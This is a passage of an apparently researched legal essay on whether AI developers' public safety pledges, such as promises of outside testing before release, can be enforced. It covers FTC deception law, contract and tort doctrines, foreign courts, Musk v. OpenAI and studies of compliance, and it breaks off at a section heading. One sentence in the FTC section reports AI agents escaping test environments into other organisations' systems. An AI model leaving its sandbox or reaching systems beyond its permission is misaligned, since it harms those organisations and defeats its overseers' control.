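This is the most promising of the claims considered so far. The sentence is an express representation, and a reasonable customer would take it to mean that an outsider has reviewed every model on sale above X. That becomes untrue as soon as the developer releases such a model without outside review. The FTC would not have to show that the developer meant to break its word when it wrote the policy.

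The claim also meets the four conditions for an enforceable duty. The duty comes from Section 5, and the developer's pledge defines its content. The FTC can bring the case and obtain an order. State attorneys general can act under similarly worded consumer protection statutes, many of which also let customers sue.

This view is weakest on materiality. If the developer mentioned the outside test when it sold the model to hospitals, the FTC would have little difficulty showing that the promise was material. If the promise appeared only on page 30 of a technical policy that no customer opened, the developer could try to rebut the presumption that express claims are material. The FTC would probably still have the stronger argument if the promise concerned safety and the developer had put it where customers could see it.

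Suppose the developer had announced on the morning of release that no outsider had tested the model, and had prominently corrected its policy. New customers would know the truth, so most of the deception claim would disappear, even though the model would be just as dangerous. People who had paid earlier in reliance on the old promise might still complain. Whether a company may change its policy this way is a separate question.

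### The test case under "should"

The result changes if the only promise is the White House accord's statement of what the signatories "believe each company should implement".

A statement of belief can give rise to a deception claim. In *Omnicare* (2015), a securities case, the Supreme Court explained that an opinion can be false if the speaker does not hold it, and can mislead if it leaves out facts that undercut its apparent basis. A company that signed the accord but privately thought outside audits were worthless would have misstated its belief. Proving that would require internal documents. The developer in the test case may also sincerely believe in audits despite having released an untested model.

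The accord's closing sentence, which uses the words "committed to doing this", is firmer but doesn't define the controls. In an undated commentary, AI Central claims that every signatory already had safety teams, outside evaluations and board-level oversight when it signed. If so, the sentence was true at the time, and the companies promised little beyond what they were already doing.

The FTC could try to rely on net impression. An ordinary viewer who saw six technology leaders sign a document beside the President might conclude that outsiders now check their companies' safety controls. A signatory that had never hired an auditor would then have created a false impression, particularly if it advertised its signature to customers. Trump's comparison of the accord to a constitution would add little, since the comparison was not the company's.

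Even on that generous reading, the test case fails because the accord calls for audits of a company's controls, not a test of each model. The 2023 commitments would serve the FTC better. Kelley Drye singles out their promise of testing as one the agency could enforce.

### Promises that were sincere

If the pledge says "we will", the developer's best defence is that it meant what it wrote. A promise is not a prediction or a report, so breaking it does not make it a lie. If a man promises in January to repay a loan in June, then loses his job and can't pay, he has broken his word but did not lie in January. The general law of fraud likewise treats a promise as a false statement only if the person who made it did not intend to keep it.

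The FTC's cases rest on a wider idea of what a published promise conveys. Toysmart, an online toy shop, had told customers that it would never share their personal information with third parties. When it failed in 2000, it offered its customer list for sale. There was no sign that it had planned this from the start, but the FTC sued it for deception. On the agency's theory, offering the list for sale made the promise misleading, whatever Toysmart had intended when it wrote the policy. That case also settled, so it is evidence of how the agency reads the law rather than how a court would.

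A developer's framework can be read the same way. While the text stays on its website, the developer is still telling customers how it decides on releases, and a statement that was true in March may be false by September. The theory is strongest against a developer that leaves its promise up while doing the opposite, and weaker against a single sentence in an old speech, which readers would not take as a description of current practice.

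Since 27 September 2026, EU consumer law has treated claims about future environmental performance as potentially misleading unless the company making them has a detailed, public plan to support them, which an independent expert checks regularly. A company that promises to be carbon-neutral by 2040 therefore cannot defend itself merely by saying that it sincerely hopes to be. A similar rule for AI safety would require a developer that promises outside testing to show that it has engaged an evaluator. No such rule exists, but some American states require large developers to follow the frameworks they publish.

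### Whether customers care

Probably few people, if any, choose a chatbot because of its developer's policy on biological weapons. They mostly compare price and quality. The danger that an outside test is meant to catch often falls on strangers, so a developer that lies about tests for weapons-related capabilities may not put its customers at risk, unlike a car maker that lies about brakes.

That difference weakens the presumption that safety claims are material. The FTC presumes in its statement that consumers care about safety, but it is unclear whether this extends to the safety of people who never buy the product. Consumers sometimes pay for benefits to others, as with free-range eggs or fair-trade coffee, and courts have accepted that such claims can matter to a purchase. But sellers print those claims on the packet, while developers publish their frameworks as long technical documents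 whose closest readers are researchers, employees and officials.

The objection is less convincing for business customers. A bank that builds a service on a model is accountable for what the model does, so it may well ask whether an outsider has tested it. The developer's own conduct is also evidence. If its sales staff send the framework to customers, the developer can hardly argue that customers do not care about it.

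Some frameworks also separate advice to others from promises about the company itself. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July, has one part headed "Our Recommendations for Industry-Wide Safety" and another on the company's own risk reports and their external review. A deception claim based on the recommendations would have trouble showing that they were material or false, but a customer might reasonably rely on the passages about the company's own reports.

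### *Kasky v. Nike* and protected speech

AI safety is a political subject, so developers could argue that the First Amendment protects what they say about it. The closest precedent is a lawsuit against Nike. In the 1990s, critics accused the company of tolerating abuse and illegally low pay in the Asian factories that made its products. Nike denied this in press releases and in letters to newspapers, university presidents and athletic directors. Marc Kasky, a Californian who did not claim to have been harmed, sued in 1998 under the state's unfair competition and false advertising laws.

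Nike answered that it was taking part in a public debate. The California Supreme Court held in 2002, by four votes to three, that the statements were commercial speech. It considered the speaker, the audience and the content. Nike sold shoes, addressed actual and potential customers, and made factual claims about its own operations to keep sales up. The Constitution protects commercial speech less than political speech and does not protect it at all if it misleads. The dissenters objected that Nike's critics could make careless accusations with full constitutional protection while Nike risked liability for every error in its reply.

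The U.S. Supreme Court agreed to review the case but dismissed it in 2003 without deciding the question. Nike then settled for $1.5 million, which was paid to a group that monitors factories. No court ever found that Nike's statements were false. California voters later limited private suits under the state law to plaintiffs who had lost money or property, so someone in Kasky's position could no longer sue.

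The reasoning still fits the test case fairly well. A developer sells models, customers are among the readers of its framework, and a statement about when it releases a model concerns its own operations. An essay by its chief executive arguing that governments should slow AI development would get full protection, even if competitors considered it self-serving. The accord contains both kinds of statement. "We believe each company should" belongs to the policy debate, which is another reason a deception claim based on it would be hard to win.

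Civil liberties groups accept this distinction even when they oppose the FTC. In July 2026 the agency proposed a policy on AI systems that, in its view, suppress accurate answers. In *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026), those two groups and the Electronic Frontier Foundation argued that the proposal would make the government an arbiter of truth. But they wrote that the FTC still has "ample authority" over AI companies' claims about marketing and security, and that its power over deception covers specific false statements tied to commercial injury. A promise about testing is specific enough, but whether breaking it causes commercial injury would again depend on whether customers relied on it when they bought the model.

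### The FTC investigation of 2026

The FTC is now investigating companies that made these pledges, including Anthropic and OpenAI. It confirmed the investigation on 30 September 2026, the day after the accord. CBS News reports in *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* that the investigation began in the summer, so the accord did not prompt it. Capelouto and Gold (2026) report in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* that it also covers METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and had examined some of the companies' safety incidents.

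Those incidents, in which AI agents got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems, seem to be the FTC's main concern. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) describes the subject of the probe as possible unfair or deceptive acts and harm to consumers. Unfairness is a separate ground from deception. A practice can be unfair without any false statement if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. If the FTC proceeded on that basis, the companies' pledges might play no part in the case.

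In mid-October the FTC sent civil subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) describes public concern about frontier models as the background. According to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, the subpoenas cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. The request for marketing materials is the best sign that the FTC is considering a deception claim, because it would need them to compare what the companies told customers with what happened. The request does not show that the FTC has a particular safety pledge in mind.

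The FTC went further on 26 October, the day Anthropic filed to go public, and demanded that the company's executives testify (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). An FTC spokesman told Axios that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic warned investors that the investigation could be expensive and might force it to change the design of its models.

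FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has sent mixed signals about these companies. He told Reuters in September that they must answer for harm their chatbots cause, and that logs showed the systems following instructions instead of acting on their own. AI Central reports that he has also called the leading developers' safety campaign a way to lock out competitors. If he holds that view, he might want to punish a developer for boasting about safety, or he might see little value in making it keep its promise. Consumers cannot force him to act, because only the FTC can enforce Section 5.

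State officials don't have to wait for him, and on 14 October eight states sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, alleging that ChatGPT harms minors. As for the federal investigation, Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) reported on 4 November that the FTC had announced no formal action against either company and had given no date for the testimony.

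## The view that reliance or assumed responsibility creates a duty

Someone who lost money or was injured after a developer broke its promise does not have to wait for the FTC to act, because private law offers several claims that require no completed contract. American courts can enforce a promise because someone relied on it, and they can hold a company liable for taking on a protective task and then doing it carelessly. German law imposes duties on people who are still negotiating. These claims depend on the dealings between the developer and the particular claimant, so the same promise might bind the developer to a hospital that bought its model but not to the hospital's patients.

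### When an advertisement is a contract

A public promise can sometimes be a contract. In 1891 the Carbolic Smoke Ball Company sold a rubber ball filled with carbolic acid powder, which customers puffed up their noses to ward off influenza. It advertised that it would pay £100 to anyone who caught influenza after using the ball three times a day for two weeks, and that it had deposited £1,000 with a bank to show its sincerity. Louisa Carlill bought a ball, used it as directed for nearly two months, caught influenza and claimed the £100.

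The company refused to pay, arguing that nobody would take the advertisement seriously and that it could not make a contract with the whole world. The English Court of Appeal ruled against it in *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Co* (1893) and made it pay. The judges took the deposit as proof that the company meant its promise, and they treated the advertisement as an offer to anyone who met its conditions. Carlill accepted the offer by using the ball, and the inconvenience of using it was what she gave in return. Lawyers call this a unilateral contract because only one side makes a promise.

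The promise in the test case is just as public, but the developer doesn't ask readers to do anything, so they have no way to accept it. A bug bounty, in which a developer offers to pay outsiders who find flaws in its systems, is much closer to the smoke ball offer. If the developer had offered a million dollars to the first person to prove that it had released an untested model above threshold X, someone with the right documents could probably claim the money, but a court would only order the developer to pay, not to test the model.

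### Promissory estoppel

In 1891 a Nebraska man gave his granddaughter, Katie Scothorn, a written promise of $2,000 so that she would not have to work. She left her job as a bookkeeper, and he died without paying most of the money. The promise was not a contract because she had given nothing in return, but the Nebraska Supreme Court held in *Ricketts v. Scothorn* (1898) that his estate could not refuse to pay after she had acted on the promise.

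Samuel Williston, who wrote a leading treatise on contracts, gave this idea the name "promissory estoppel" in 1920. According to H2O's *Promissory estoppel*, a chapter in an open legal casebook, some lawyers at first expected courts to apply it only to family and charitable gifts, but courts have gone well beyond those. The modern rule is section 90 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an unofficial summary of American law that judges often follow. Under the text in H2O's *Restatement (2d) 90 Promise Reasonably Inducing Action or Forbearance*, a claimant has to show that:

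- the defendant made a promise;
- the defendant should reasonably have expected it to lead the recipient or a third person to act, or to refrain from acting;
- the promise did have that effect; and
- only enforcing the promise can avoid injustice.

The court may limit the remedy "as justice requires", so claimants often recover only what they spent or gave up, not everything the promise would have brought them. Section 90 also lets a charity enforce a donor's pledge without proving that it relied on the money, but this exception doesn't cover safety pledges.

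English courts are less willing than American courts to enforce a promise because someone relied on it. In *Combe v Combe* (1951), a man had promised his former wife £100 a year and never paid. The Court of Appeal held that she could not sue on the promise, because promissory estoppel generally protects a defendant and does not give a claimant a new right. Someone who relied on the developer's framework would therefore do better in an American court.

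### Liability for conduct in negotiations

German law protects some of the same people through a duty that arises before any contract. Under section 311(2) of the Civil Code, translated in LawEuro's *Division 3. Contractual obligations* (2021), the duty begins when people start negotiating. It can also begin when someone prepares for a contract by giving the other side an opportunity to affect his rights or interests, or through similar business contacts. Each side must then have regard for the other's rights and interests under section 241(2), and must pay compensation if it culpably fails to. Neither side has to conclude the contract.

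The doctrine, known as *culpa in contrahendo* (fault in contracting), grew partly out of accidents to shoppers. In 1911 the Reich's supreme civil court allowed a claim by a woman who was hit by falling rolls of linoleum as she was about to buy some. In 1976 the Federal Court of Justice allowed one by a girl who slipped on a vegetable leaf in a supermarket while her mother was shopping. *Culpa in Contrahendo* (Max-EuP 2012), an entry in an encyclopedia of European private law, treats such cases as tort claims in substance. It describes the doctrine's scope as still controversial where one side breaks off talks or withholds information.

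Withdrawing from negotiations is rarely enough to create liability. Wessing Berenberg-Gossler Zimmermann Lange's *The purchase and sale of companies in Germany* explains that even an irresponsible withdrawal does not automatically lead to compensation, unless the withdrawing party had given the other a justified reason to expect a contract. In the well-known American case *Hoffman v. Red Owl Stores* (1965), the court reached a similar result through promissory estoppel. A Wisconsin baker sold his bakery because a supermarket chain assured him that $18,000 would get him a store. The chain then asked for more, and the court let him recover losses although the two sides had never agreed on a contract.

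### Taking on a protective task

In American tort law, a bystander usually has no duty to rescue a drowning stranger. But he may be liable if he tells swimmers who are on their way to help that he will do it, they turn back, and he then gives up without good reason. Sections 323 and 324A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts apply this idea to anyone who undertakes to provide a protective service, paid or not.

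Section 323 covers harm to the person who was to receive the service. The version in Kansas Courts' *Cunningham v. Braum's Ice Cream* requires that the defendant's failure to take reasonable care physically harmed that person, and that either the failure increased the risk of harm or the harm came from reliance on the undertaking.

Section 324A extends liability to third parties. Advocate Magazine's *Absent a special relationship between plaintiff and defendant* lists the elements as California courts apply them. The defendant must have undertaken a service for someone else that it should have recognised as necessary to protect third persons. It must have failed to use reasonable care and so caused them physical harm. The claimant must also prove that the carelessness increased the risk, that the defendant had taken over a duty someone else owed to the third person, or that the harm resulted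 from reliance on the undertaking.

Judges disagree about whose reliance counts. A dissenting judge in *Daugherty v. Fuller Engineering Service Corp* criticised the majority for requiring reliance by the injured person, noting that the Restatement's commentary also accepts reliance by the party for whom the defendant undertook the service. On the dissenter's reading, a developer could owe a duty to a stranger who had never heard of it if a government testing body skipped its own test because it expected the developer's promised test.

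For a safety pledge, the hardest element to prove is the undertaking. In *Bell v. Hutsell* (2011), parents had told their son that there was to be no drinking at his party, but guests alledgedly drank anyway, and one of them later died. The Illinois Supreme Court found no voluntary undertaking because the parents had stated an intention but done nothing to carry it out. Kansas courts likewise require proof that the defendant assumed an obligation or intended to provide a service for someone else's benefit. The Restatement leaves open whether a promise can ever be enough if the defendant has not begun to perform it.

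A duty based on assumed responsibility can favour the less careful company. A developer that hires an evaluator and then obstructs the test may be liable because it began a protective task and did it badly, while a developer that never hires an evaluator can argue that it assumed no responsibility.

A promise to protect the public may also create no duty to any particular person. In *Roe v. Kansas Dept. of SRS*, the Kansas Court of Appeals treated a state agency's statutory duty to investigate reports of child abuse as owed to the public at large, although the agency could take on a duty to an individual child by an affirmative act or agreement. A developer would argue that its framework is also addressed to the public at large.

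### Corporate codes in court

Judges have already decided whether companies owe strangers a duty to keep the promises in their codes of conduct. Wal-Mart adopted labour standards for its suppliers in 1992 and made them part of its supply contracts. In 2005 factory workers from China, Bangladesh, Indonesia, Swaziland and Nicaragua sued, alleging that Wal-Mart knew its suppliers were violating the standards. They claimed that only eight per cent of its audits in 2004 were unannounced, and that its low prices and short deadlines forced suppliers to violate the standards.

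In *Doe v. Wal-Mart*, the workers relied on a sentence in which Wal-Mart said it "will undertake affirmative measures, such as on-site inspection", to put the standards into effect. Gould (2009), writing for the Ninth Circuit, held that Wal-Mart had only reserved a right to inspect, although the wording looks like a promise. The sentence appeared under the heading "Right of Inspection", and the paragraph set out consequences for suppliers that broke the rules but none for Wal-Mart if it failed to inspect. Because Wal-Mart had not promised to monitor suppliers, the workers had nothing to enforce as third-party beneficiaries (people a contract is meant to benefit although they did not sign it). Their negligent undertaking claim failed for the same reason, and the inspections Wal-Mart did carry out created no duty to protect them. The court dismissed the case without a trial.

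The Wal-Mart precedent would hurt a claimant who relied on the White House accord more than one who relied on the framework in the test case. The framework's words "We will not release" cannot be read as reserving a right. The developer also releases the dangerous product itself, whereas Wal-Mart bought from the companies that mistreated the workers. But frameworks seldom state any consequence for a company that breaks its own commitments. Wal-Mart's code didn't either, and Gould counted that against the workers.

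English judges have been more willing to let such claims go ahead. In *Vedanta Resources v Lungowe* (2019), some 1,800 Zambian villagers sued over pollution from a copper mine owned by a subsidiary of Vedanta, a British company. Vedanta had published a report describing how its board oversaw its subsidiaries' environmental standards. Lord Briggs, for the UK Supreme Court, wrote that a parent company may become responsible to outsiders if it actively enforces its group-wide policies. He added that the same may be true if it merely claims in published materials to supervise its subsidiaries in that way, because doing nothing could then be "the abdication of a responsibility which it has publicly undertaken".

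That remark is the most useful for a claimant in the test case, and it is hard to reconcile with *Bell v. Hutsell*. In Lord Briggs's view, a company's public claim to exercise control can matter even if the company never exercised any.

In *Okpabi v Royal Dutch Shell* (2021), the Supreme Court applied the same approach to claims by more than 40,000 people in the Niger Delta over oil spills from pipelines that Shell's Nigerian subsidiary ran. The Court of Appeal had thought that Shell's group-wide safety policies could not by themselves create a duty of care. The Supreme Court rejected this general limit and found the claims arguable, relying heavily on internal documents about how Shell managed its subsidiaries.

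Both judgments decided only that the claimants had a real issue to try in England, not that either company was liable. Vedanta later settled without admitting liability. Shell still disputes its responsibility for spills in Nigeria. Law360's *Shell Blames Nigerian Oil Spills On Criminal Theft Gangs* reports Shell's argument that communities cannot use alleged systemic failings to hold it liable for damage that thieves largely caused. A developer would have a similar defence if a criminal used its model to hurt somebody.

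### Soft law and the unwritten duty of care

Dutch law gives judges more discretion. Under Article 6:162 of the Dutch Civil Code, a person can act unlawfully by violating an unwritten standard of proper social conduct. The environmental group Milieudefensie relied on that standard when it sued Shell over climate change. In 2021, the District Court in The Hague ordered the company to cut its group's emissions, including those from the products it sells, by a net 45 per cent from 2019 levels by 2030.

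In November 2024, the Hague Court of Appeal overturned the order in *Shell Plc v. Milieudefensie* (2024) but held that Shell still has an obligation to counter dangerous climate change. It found that a civil court could not set the reduction at 45 per cent or any other figure. To interpret the unwritten standard, the court drew on human rights and on soft law such as the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights and the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. Neither document is legally binding, but the court noted that Shell had endorsed both. It also rejected Shell's argument that climate policy belongs to the legislature alone, because neither the EU nor the Netherlands had declared its rules exhaustive.

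Shell won partly because it had a voluntary target. The judges found that it was on course to cut emissions from its own operations enough, so they saw no threatened breach to prevent. For emissions from its products, they found no scientific consensus on a percentage cut that a single oil and gas company had to make.

Nollkaemper, in *Lessons of a Landmark Lost*, warns against reading the appeal as a ruling that companies have no obligation to reduce emissions. If that is right, the judgment could help someone who wants a Dutch court to require outside testing of AI models. The Seoul commitments and the developers' own frameworks could serve as soft law. The court would not need to calculate a figure, since a model has either had an outside test or not. An association could enforce the duty by suing on behalf of residents under Dutch rules on collective claims.

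The analogy is still far from enough to win a case. The judges in The Hague could rely on decades of climate science and several human rights judgments, while there is much less agreement about what AI models might do. A 2022 UN expert report they cited criticized many corporate net-zero pledges for lacking detail and concluded that regulation would be needed to make them enforceable.

The Dutch Supreme Court heard the case on 22 May 2026, according to AFP's *Shell clashes with climate activists in Dutch Supreme Court* (2026). Chambers' *Climate Change Regulation 2026* (2026) expected the advocate general's opinion in late 2026 or early 2027 and a judgment between April and September 2027. Milieudefensie has also begun a second case against Shell. Loyens & Loeff's *Background of the Shell litigation* describes it as part of a trend in which claimants ask for specific preventive conduct instead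 of an abstract result. A demand that an AI developer have its model tested by outsiders before release would fit that trend.

Courts in neighbouring countries have not settled the matter. In May 2026 the German Federal Court of Justice ruled in climate cases against BMW and Mercedes-Benz and, according to Chambers, did not accept that it had a role in setting such duties. A month later a Paris court held that TotalEnergies must account for the emissions from the oil and gas its customers burn (discussed in Sarliève, 2026, *Courts Are Doing Their Part on Climate. But Is Anyone Else?*). But the French claimants could rely on a 2017 statute that requires large companies to plan for such harms, so their success is weak evidence for unwritten duties.

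### What custom proves

Even without a promise, a developer may owe ordinary care to people its product could foreseeably injure. A pledge could then help show what a careful developer does.

The leading American case on industry custom is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928 the tugs *T.J. Hooper* and *Montrose* were towing coal barges north from Virginia when a gale off New Jersey sank one barge from each tow. Neither tug had a working radio, so their masters missed weather reports that led other tugs to take shelter. The tugs' owners pointed out that most tug companies did not supply radios. Judge Learned Hand accepted that common practice is usually a good measure of reasonable care, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device. The court held the owners liable.

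If most frontier developers obtained outside tests before release, an injured person could use that practice as evidence that a developer that had not done so was careless. The developer could reply that its own tests were different but just as good. If hardly any developers obtained outside tests, that fact alone would not defeat the claim. Published frameworks would help the claimant, because a developer whose framework planned for an outside test would find it hard to argue that nobody thought one was needed or possible.

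A company's own rules are limited evidence of the care it legally owes. In *Wal-Mart Stores v. Wright* (2002), a customer slipped on a puddle in an Indiana store, and the trial judge told the jury that Wal-Mart's employee manual was evidence of the care it owed her. The Indiana Supreme Court ordered a new trial because a company may set itself a higher standard than the law does, and the instruction allowed jurors to treat the two standards as the same. The judges didn't want to penalise companies for asking more of their staff. Developers could make the same argument about ambitious safety frameworks, and it is a good argument as long as the jury may still hear what the company promised.

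The plaintiffs in one pending AI case use a developer's published rules this way. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in San Francisco for negligence and defective design, among other claims. They later alleged that OpenAI had twice relaxed its published guidelines on how its models should respond to users who talk about suicide. They use the guidelines to argue that OpenAI understood the danger and chose to protect users less, an argument that doesn't require the guidelines to be a binding promise.

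### Three claimants in the test case

The three most likely plaintiffs are a hospital that buys access to the model, a stranger injured by someone who used the model to cause the harm, and a rival developer that delayed its own release because it trusted the pledge. The table lists the element that each would probably find hardest to prove.

| Route | Business customer | Injured stranger | Rival that slowed down |
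|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral contract (*Carlill*) | An act that the developer asked for | An act that the developer asked for | An act that the developer asked for |
| Promissory estoppel | A loss that enforcement must repair | Reliance on the promise | Reliance the developer should have expected |
| Voluntary undertaking | Physical harm | An undertaking that went beyond words | Physical harm |
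| Section 311(2) | A breach of duty before the contract | Any business contact with the developer | Dealings aimed at a contract |

The hospital has the best claim, if someone there read the framework before choosing a supplier. Suppose it turned down a competing offer because of the testing promise and spent $300,000 connecting the model to its records. If the developer's sales staff had sent it the framework, the developer should have expected the hospital to rely on it. But if the untested model works well, the hospital has lost nothing. It would have a loss if its insurer refused to cover the use of an untested model and it had to switch suppliers. The developer would answer that its framework allowed revisions, or that the written contract covered the whole deal.

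Under German law, the hospital's claim depends on whether the developer was still keeping its promise when the hospital signed. If the hospital signed in March and the developer broke the promise in September, the developer did nothing wrong in the negotiations. If the hospital signed in October, while the sales staff were still describing the promise as company practice, it could probably claim compensation for having been misled.

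The stranger has suffered the kind of harm that tort law takes most seriously but has probably never heard of the framework, so an ordinary negligence claim would be more promising than one based on the promise. Causation would be a serious problem for either claim. The developer promised to wait until an outsider had tested the model, not until the model had passed. It could argue that it would have read the report and released the model anyway, causing the same injury. The stranger would have to prove that the test would have revealed the danger and that the developer would then have held the model back or fixed it.

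The rival's position is unusual because it acted on the promise. Delaying a profitable model for three months to arrange outside tests, in the belief that competitors would do the same, is the kind of forbearance section 90 covers. Developers do pay attention to one another, as Anthropic's conditional commitments show, but a developer that publishes a safety policy wouldn't normally expect competitors to plan their releases around it. A judge would also ask why a company with its own lawyers had not obtained a contract, and whether enforcing a mutual delay between competitors would cause antitrust problems. Even if the rival won, its lost profits would be very hard to prove.

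### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk's case against OpenAI was the closest any court has come to trying an AI developer's founding promises. Musk helped found the company as a nonprofit in 2015 and gave it $38 million. He alleged that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who now run it, broke their promise to keep it a nonprofit. He first sued in California state court in February 2024, and his claims included breach of a "founding agreement" and promissory estoppel. He withdrew that case and brought a new one in federal court that August.

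By the trial in spring 2026, Musk was no longer relying on promissory estoppel. According to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, he claimed that OpenAI had breached a charitable trust, that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves at his expense, and that Microsoft had aided the breach by investing. He sought $150 billion in damages and Altman's removal. *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that he also wanted the court to undo the company's restructuring.

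OpenAI denied that it had made the promise. According to Gold and Delouya, its lawyers argued that Musk's donations came with no commitment to stay a nonprofit, and that he had himself pushed for a for-profit arm. In one respect, a donor is in a much better position than someone who reads a safety policy, because he can argue that he gave money for a particular purpose. If Musk could not show what OpenAI had committed to in return for $38 million, members of the public would find it even harder.

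The court never decided that question. On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims. Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* gives the time limits as three years for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. Musk argued that he had understood the extent of the change only in 2023, but the jury found that he had known of the conduct as early as 2021.

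Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) describes an appeal there in a different case, in which his company xAI accuses OpenAI of taking trade secrets.

Time limits could cause similar trouble for anyone who sues over a safety pledge that a company abandons gradually. In the test case, the breach clearly occurs on the day of the release. But outsiders may not learn for years that nobody had tested the model, and they would have to persuade a court that they could not reasonably have found out sooner.

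## Have developers kept their pledges when no law compelled them?

Few people could sue over a broken safety pledge and win, so for now the pledges depend mostly on companies choosing to keep them. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, written during the Paris AI summit of February 2025, Wildeford says companies might do so because backing out risks public anger and government intervention, provided that someone is paying attention. But Wildeford also sees a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all developers were careful, yet each gains by cutting corners while its rivals don't.

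### What sixteen companies could show

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the fifteen companies that made the 2023 commitments and Apple, which joined in July 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on their wording. One indicator was whether a company had outside experts attack its models to find weaknesses (external red-teaming). They gave a company the point only if material it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it met the indicator, and they ignored leaks and press reports. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 76 per cent, and the whole team discussed the rest.

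The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77, while Apple came last with 13. Average scores also varied a lot between commitments.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated content | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information on risks | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
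| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% |

The study gives two averages for weight security because its text gives Palantir no points and its score table gives it full marks. The figure for marking content overstates how well the companies did, since half of them made no audio or images but still got the points. The other eight averaged 84 per cent.

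On the promise closest to the test case, eight of the sixteen companies could show that outsiders had red-teamed their models. Amazon and Microsoft were among those that could not. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show tests covering every kind of risk listed in the commitments.

A low score does not prove a breach. Zero means that the researchers found no adequate published evidence, so a company that kept its promises quietly would have scored badly. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish any evidence, and a company has a good reason not to describe how it guards its model weights, because the description might help a thief. High scores need the same caution, because a company that published a good policy and then ignored it might have scored well. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for any constructive step, so Meta earned the point for protecting children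 through its work with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

A lack of published information is the clearest evidence of a broken pledge when the pledge was to report publicly. Only five of the sixteen companies had published safety evaluations. The other eleven may not all have broken their pledges, because the commitments applied only to models more powerful than those already available when a company signed, and some companies may not have released one.

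### Grades for the frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: how a company identifies risks, how it analyses them and decides what level is acceptable, how it reduces them, and who inside the company is responsible. They scored a statement that the company "may consider" a step lower than a statement that it "will" take it.

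Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33. The median was 18, and Cohere came last with 8. These are low marks against a deliberately demanding standard, but a company that copied the best provision on each point from any of the twelve companies would have scored 54. The graders work for SaferAI, which helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

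The study grades what companies have promised on paper, not whether they do it, so a careful company with a thin policy scores worse than a careless one with a detailed policy. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this and give the example of xAI, which released its model Grok 4 without a model card (a document describing how a model was built and tested), although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. The grades still help in judging compliance because they show how specific a company's promises are, and vague promises are easy to keep.

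One of the study's findings concerns conduct. The companies that signed in Seoul had promised to publish a framework before the Paris summit, but six still had not done so when they were graded months after that deadline: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. This is about as clear a breach as a voluntary pledge allows, since the task was specific and had a date. It is hard to identify any consequence the six companies faced for it.

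### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the meaning of "release"

On 25 March 2025 Google made its new model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, free for anyone to use, but published nothing about safety testing. PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* and its background notes report that on 3 April Google's head of product for Gemini said there was no model card because the release was "experimental". PauseAI campaigns against the race to build more powerful AI, so it is not a neutral source, but the dates are easy to check. On 16 April Google published a six-page card for a "preview" version, which PauseAI describes as essentially the same model. The card didn't mention outside testing. Twelve days later Google added that unnamed third parties had tested the model, and a longer report followed in late June.

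Critics cited by Fortune (2025) said in April that Google had broken promises it made to the White House and at an international summit. In August, sixty British lawmakers signed an open letter calling the delay "a troubling breach of trust". Google replied that it was meeting its commitments and that its testers included the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, according to Nolan (2025) in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*. But Google told *Time* that the institute had received the model only after the March release.

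Whether Google broke its word depends partly on what counts as a release. In Seoul, it promised to report publicly on its models' capabilities and risks and to disclose whether outsiders had helped test them. It eventually did some of both. The lawmakers asked Google to define deployment as the point when the public can use a model, to publish its reports on a fixed schedule, and to name its testers, which suggests that the commitments had left these points open. PauseAI itself accuses Google of violating the "spirit" of one commitment. Google can therefore argue that it kept to the wording, but its defence is weak on substance because calling a dangerous model experimental does not make it safer.

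The developer in the test case could try the same argument. It promised not to "release" an untested model, but unless its framework defines that word, it could offer the model to millions of people as an experiment and claim that this was not a release.

Public criticism had some effect, since Google disclosed more at each stage. But people had already been using the model for three weeks when the first report appeared. Other developers were also disclosing less. Nolan notes that Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as brief as Google's, and that OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". When several companies lower their standards at about the same time, each risks less damage to its reputation.

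### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

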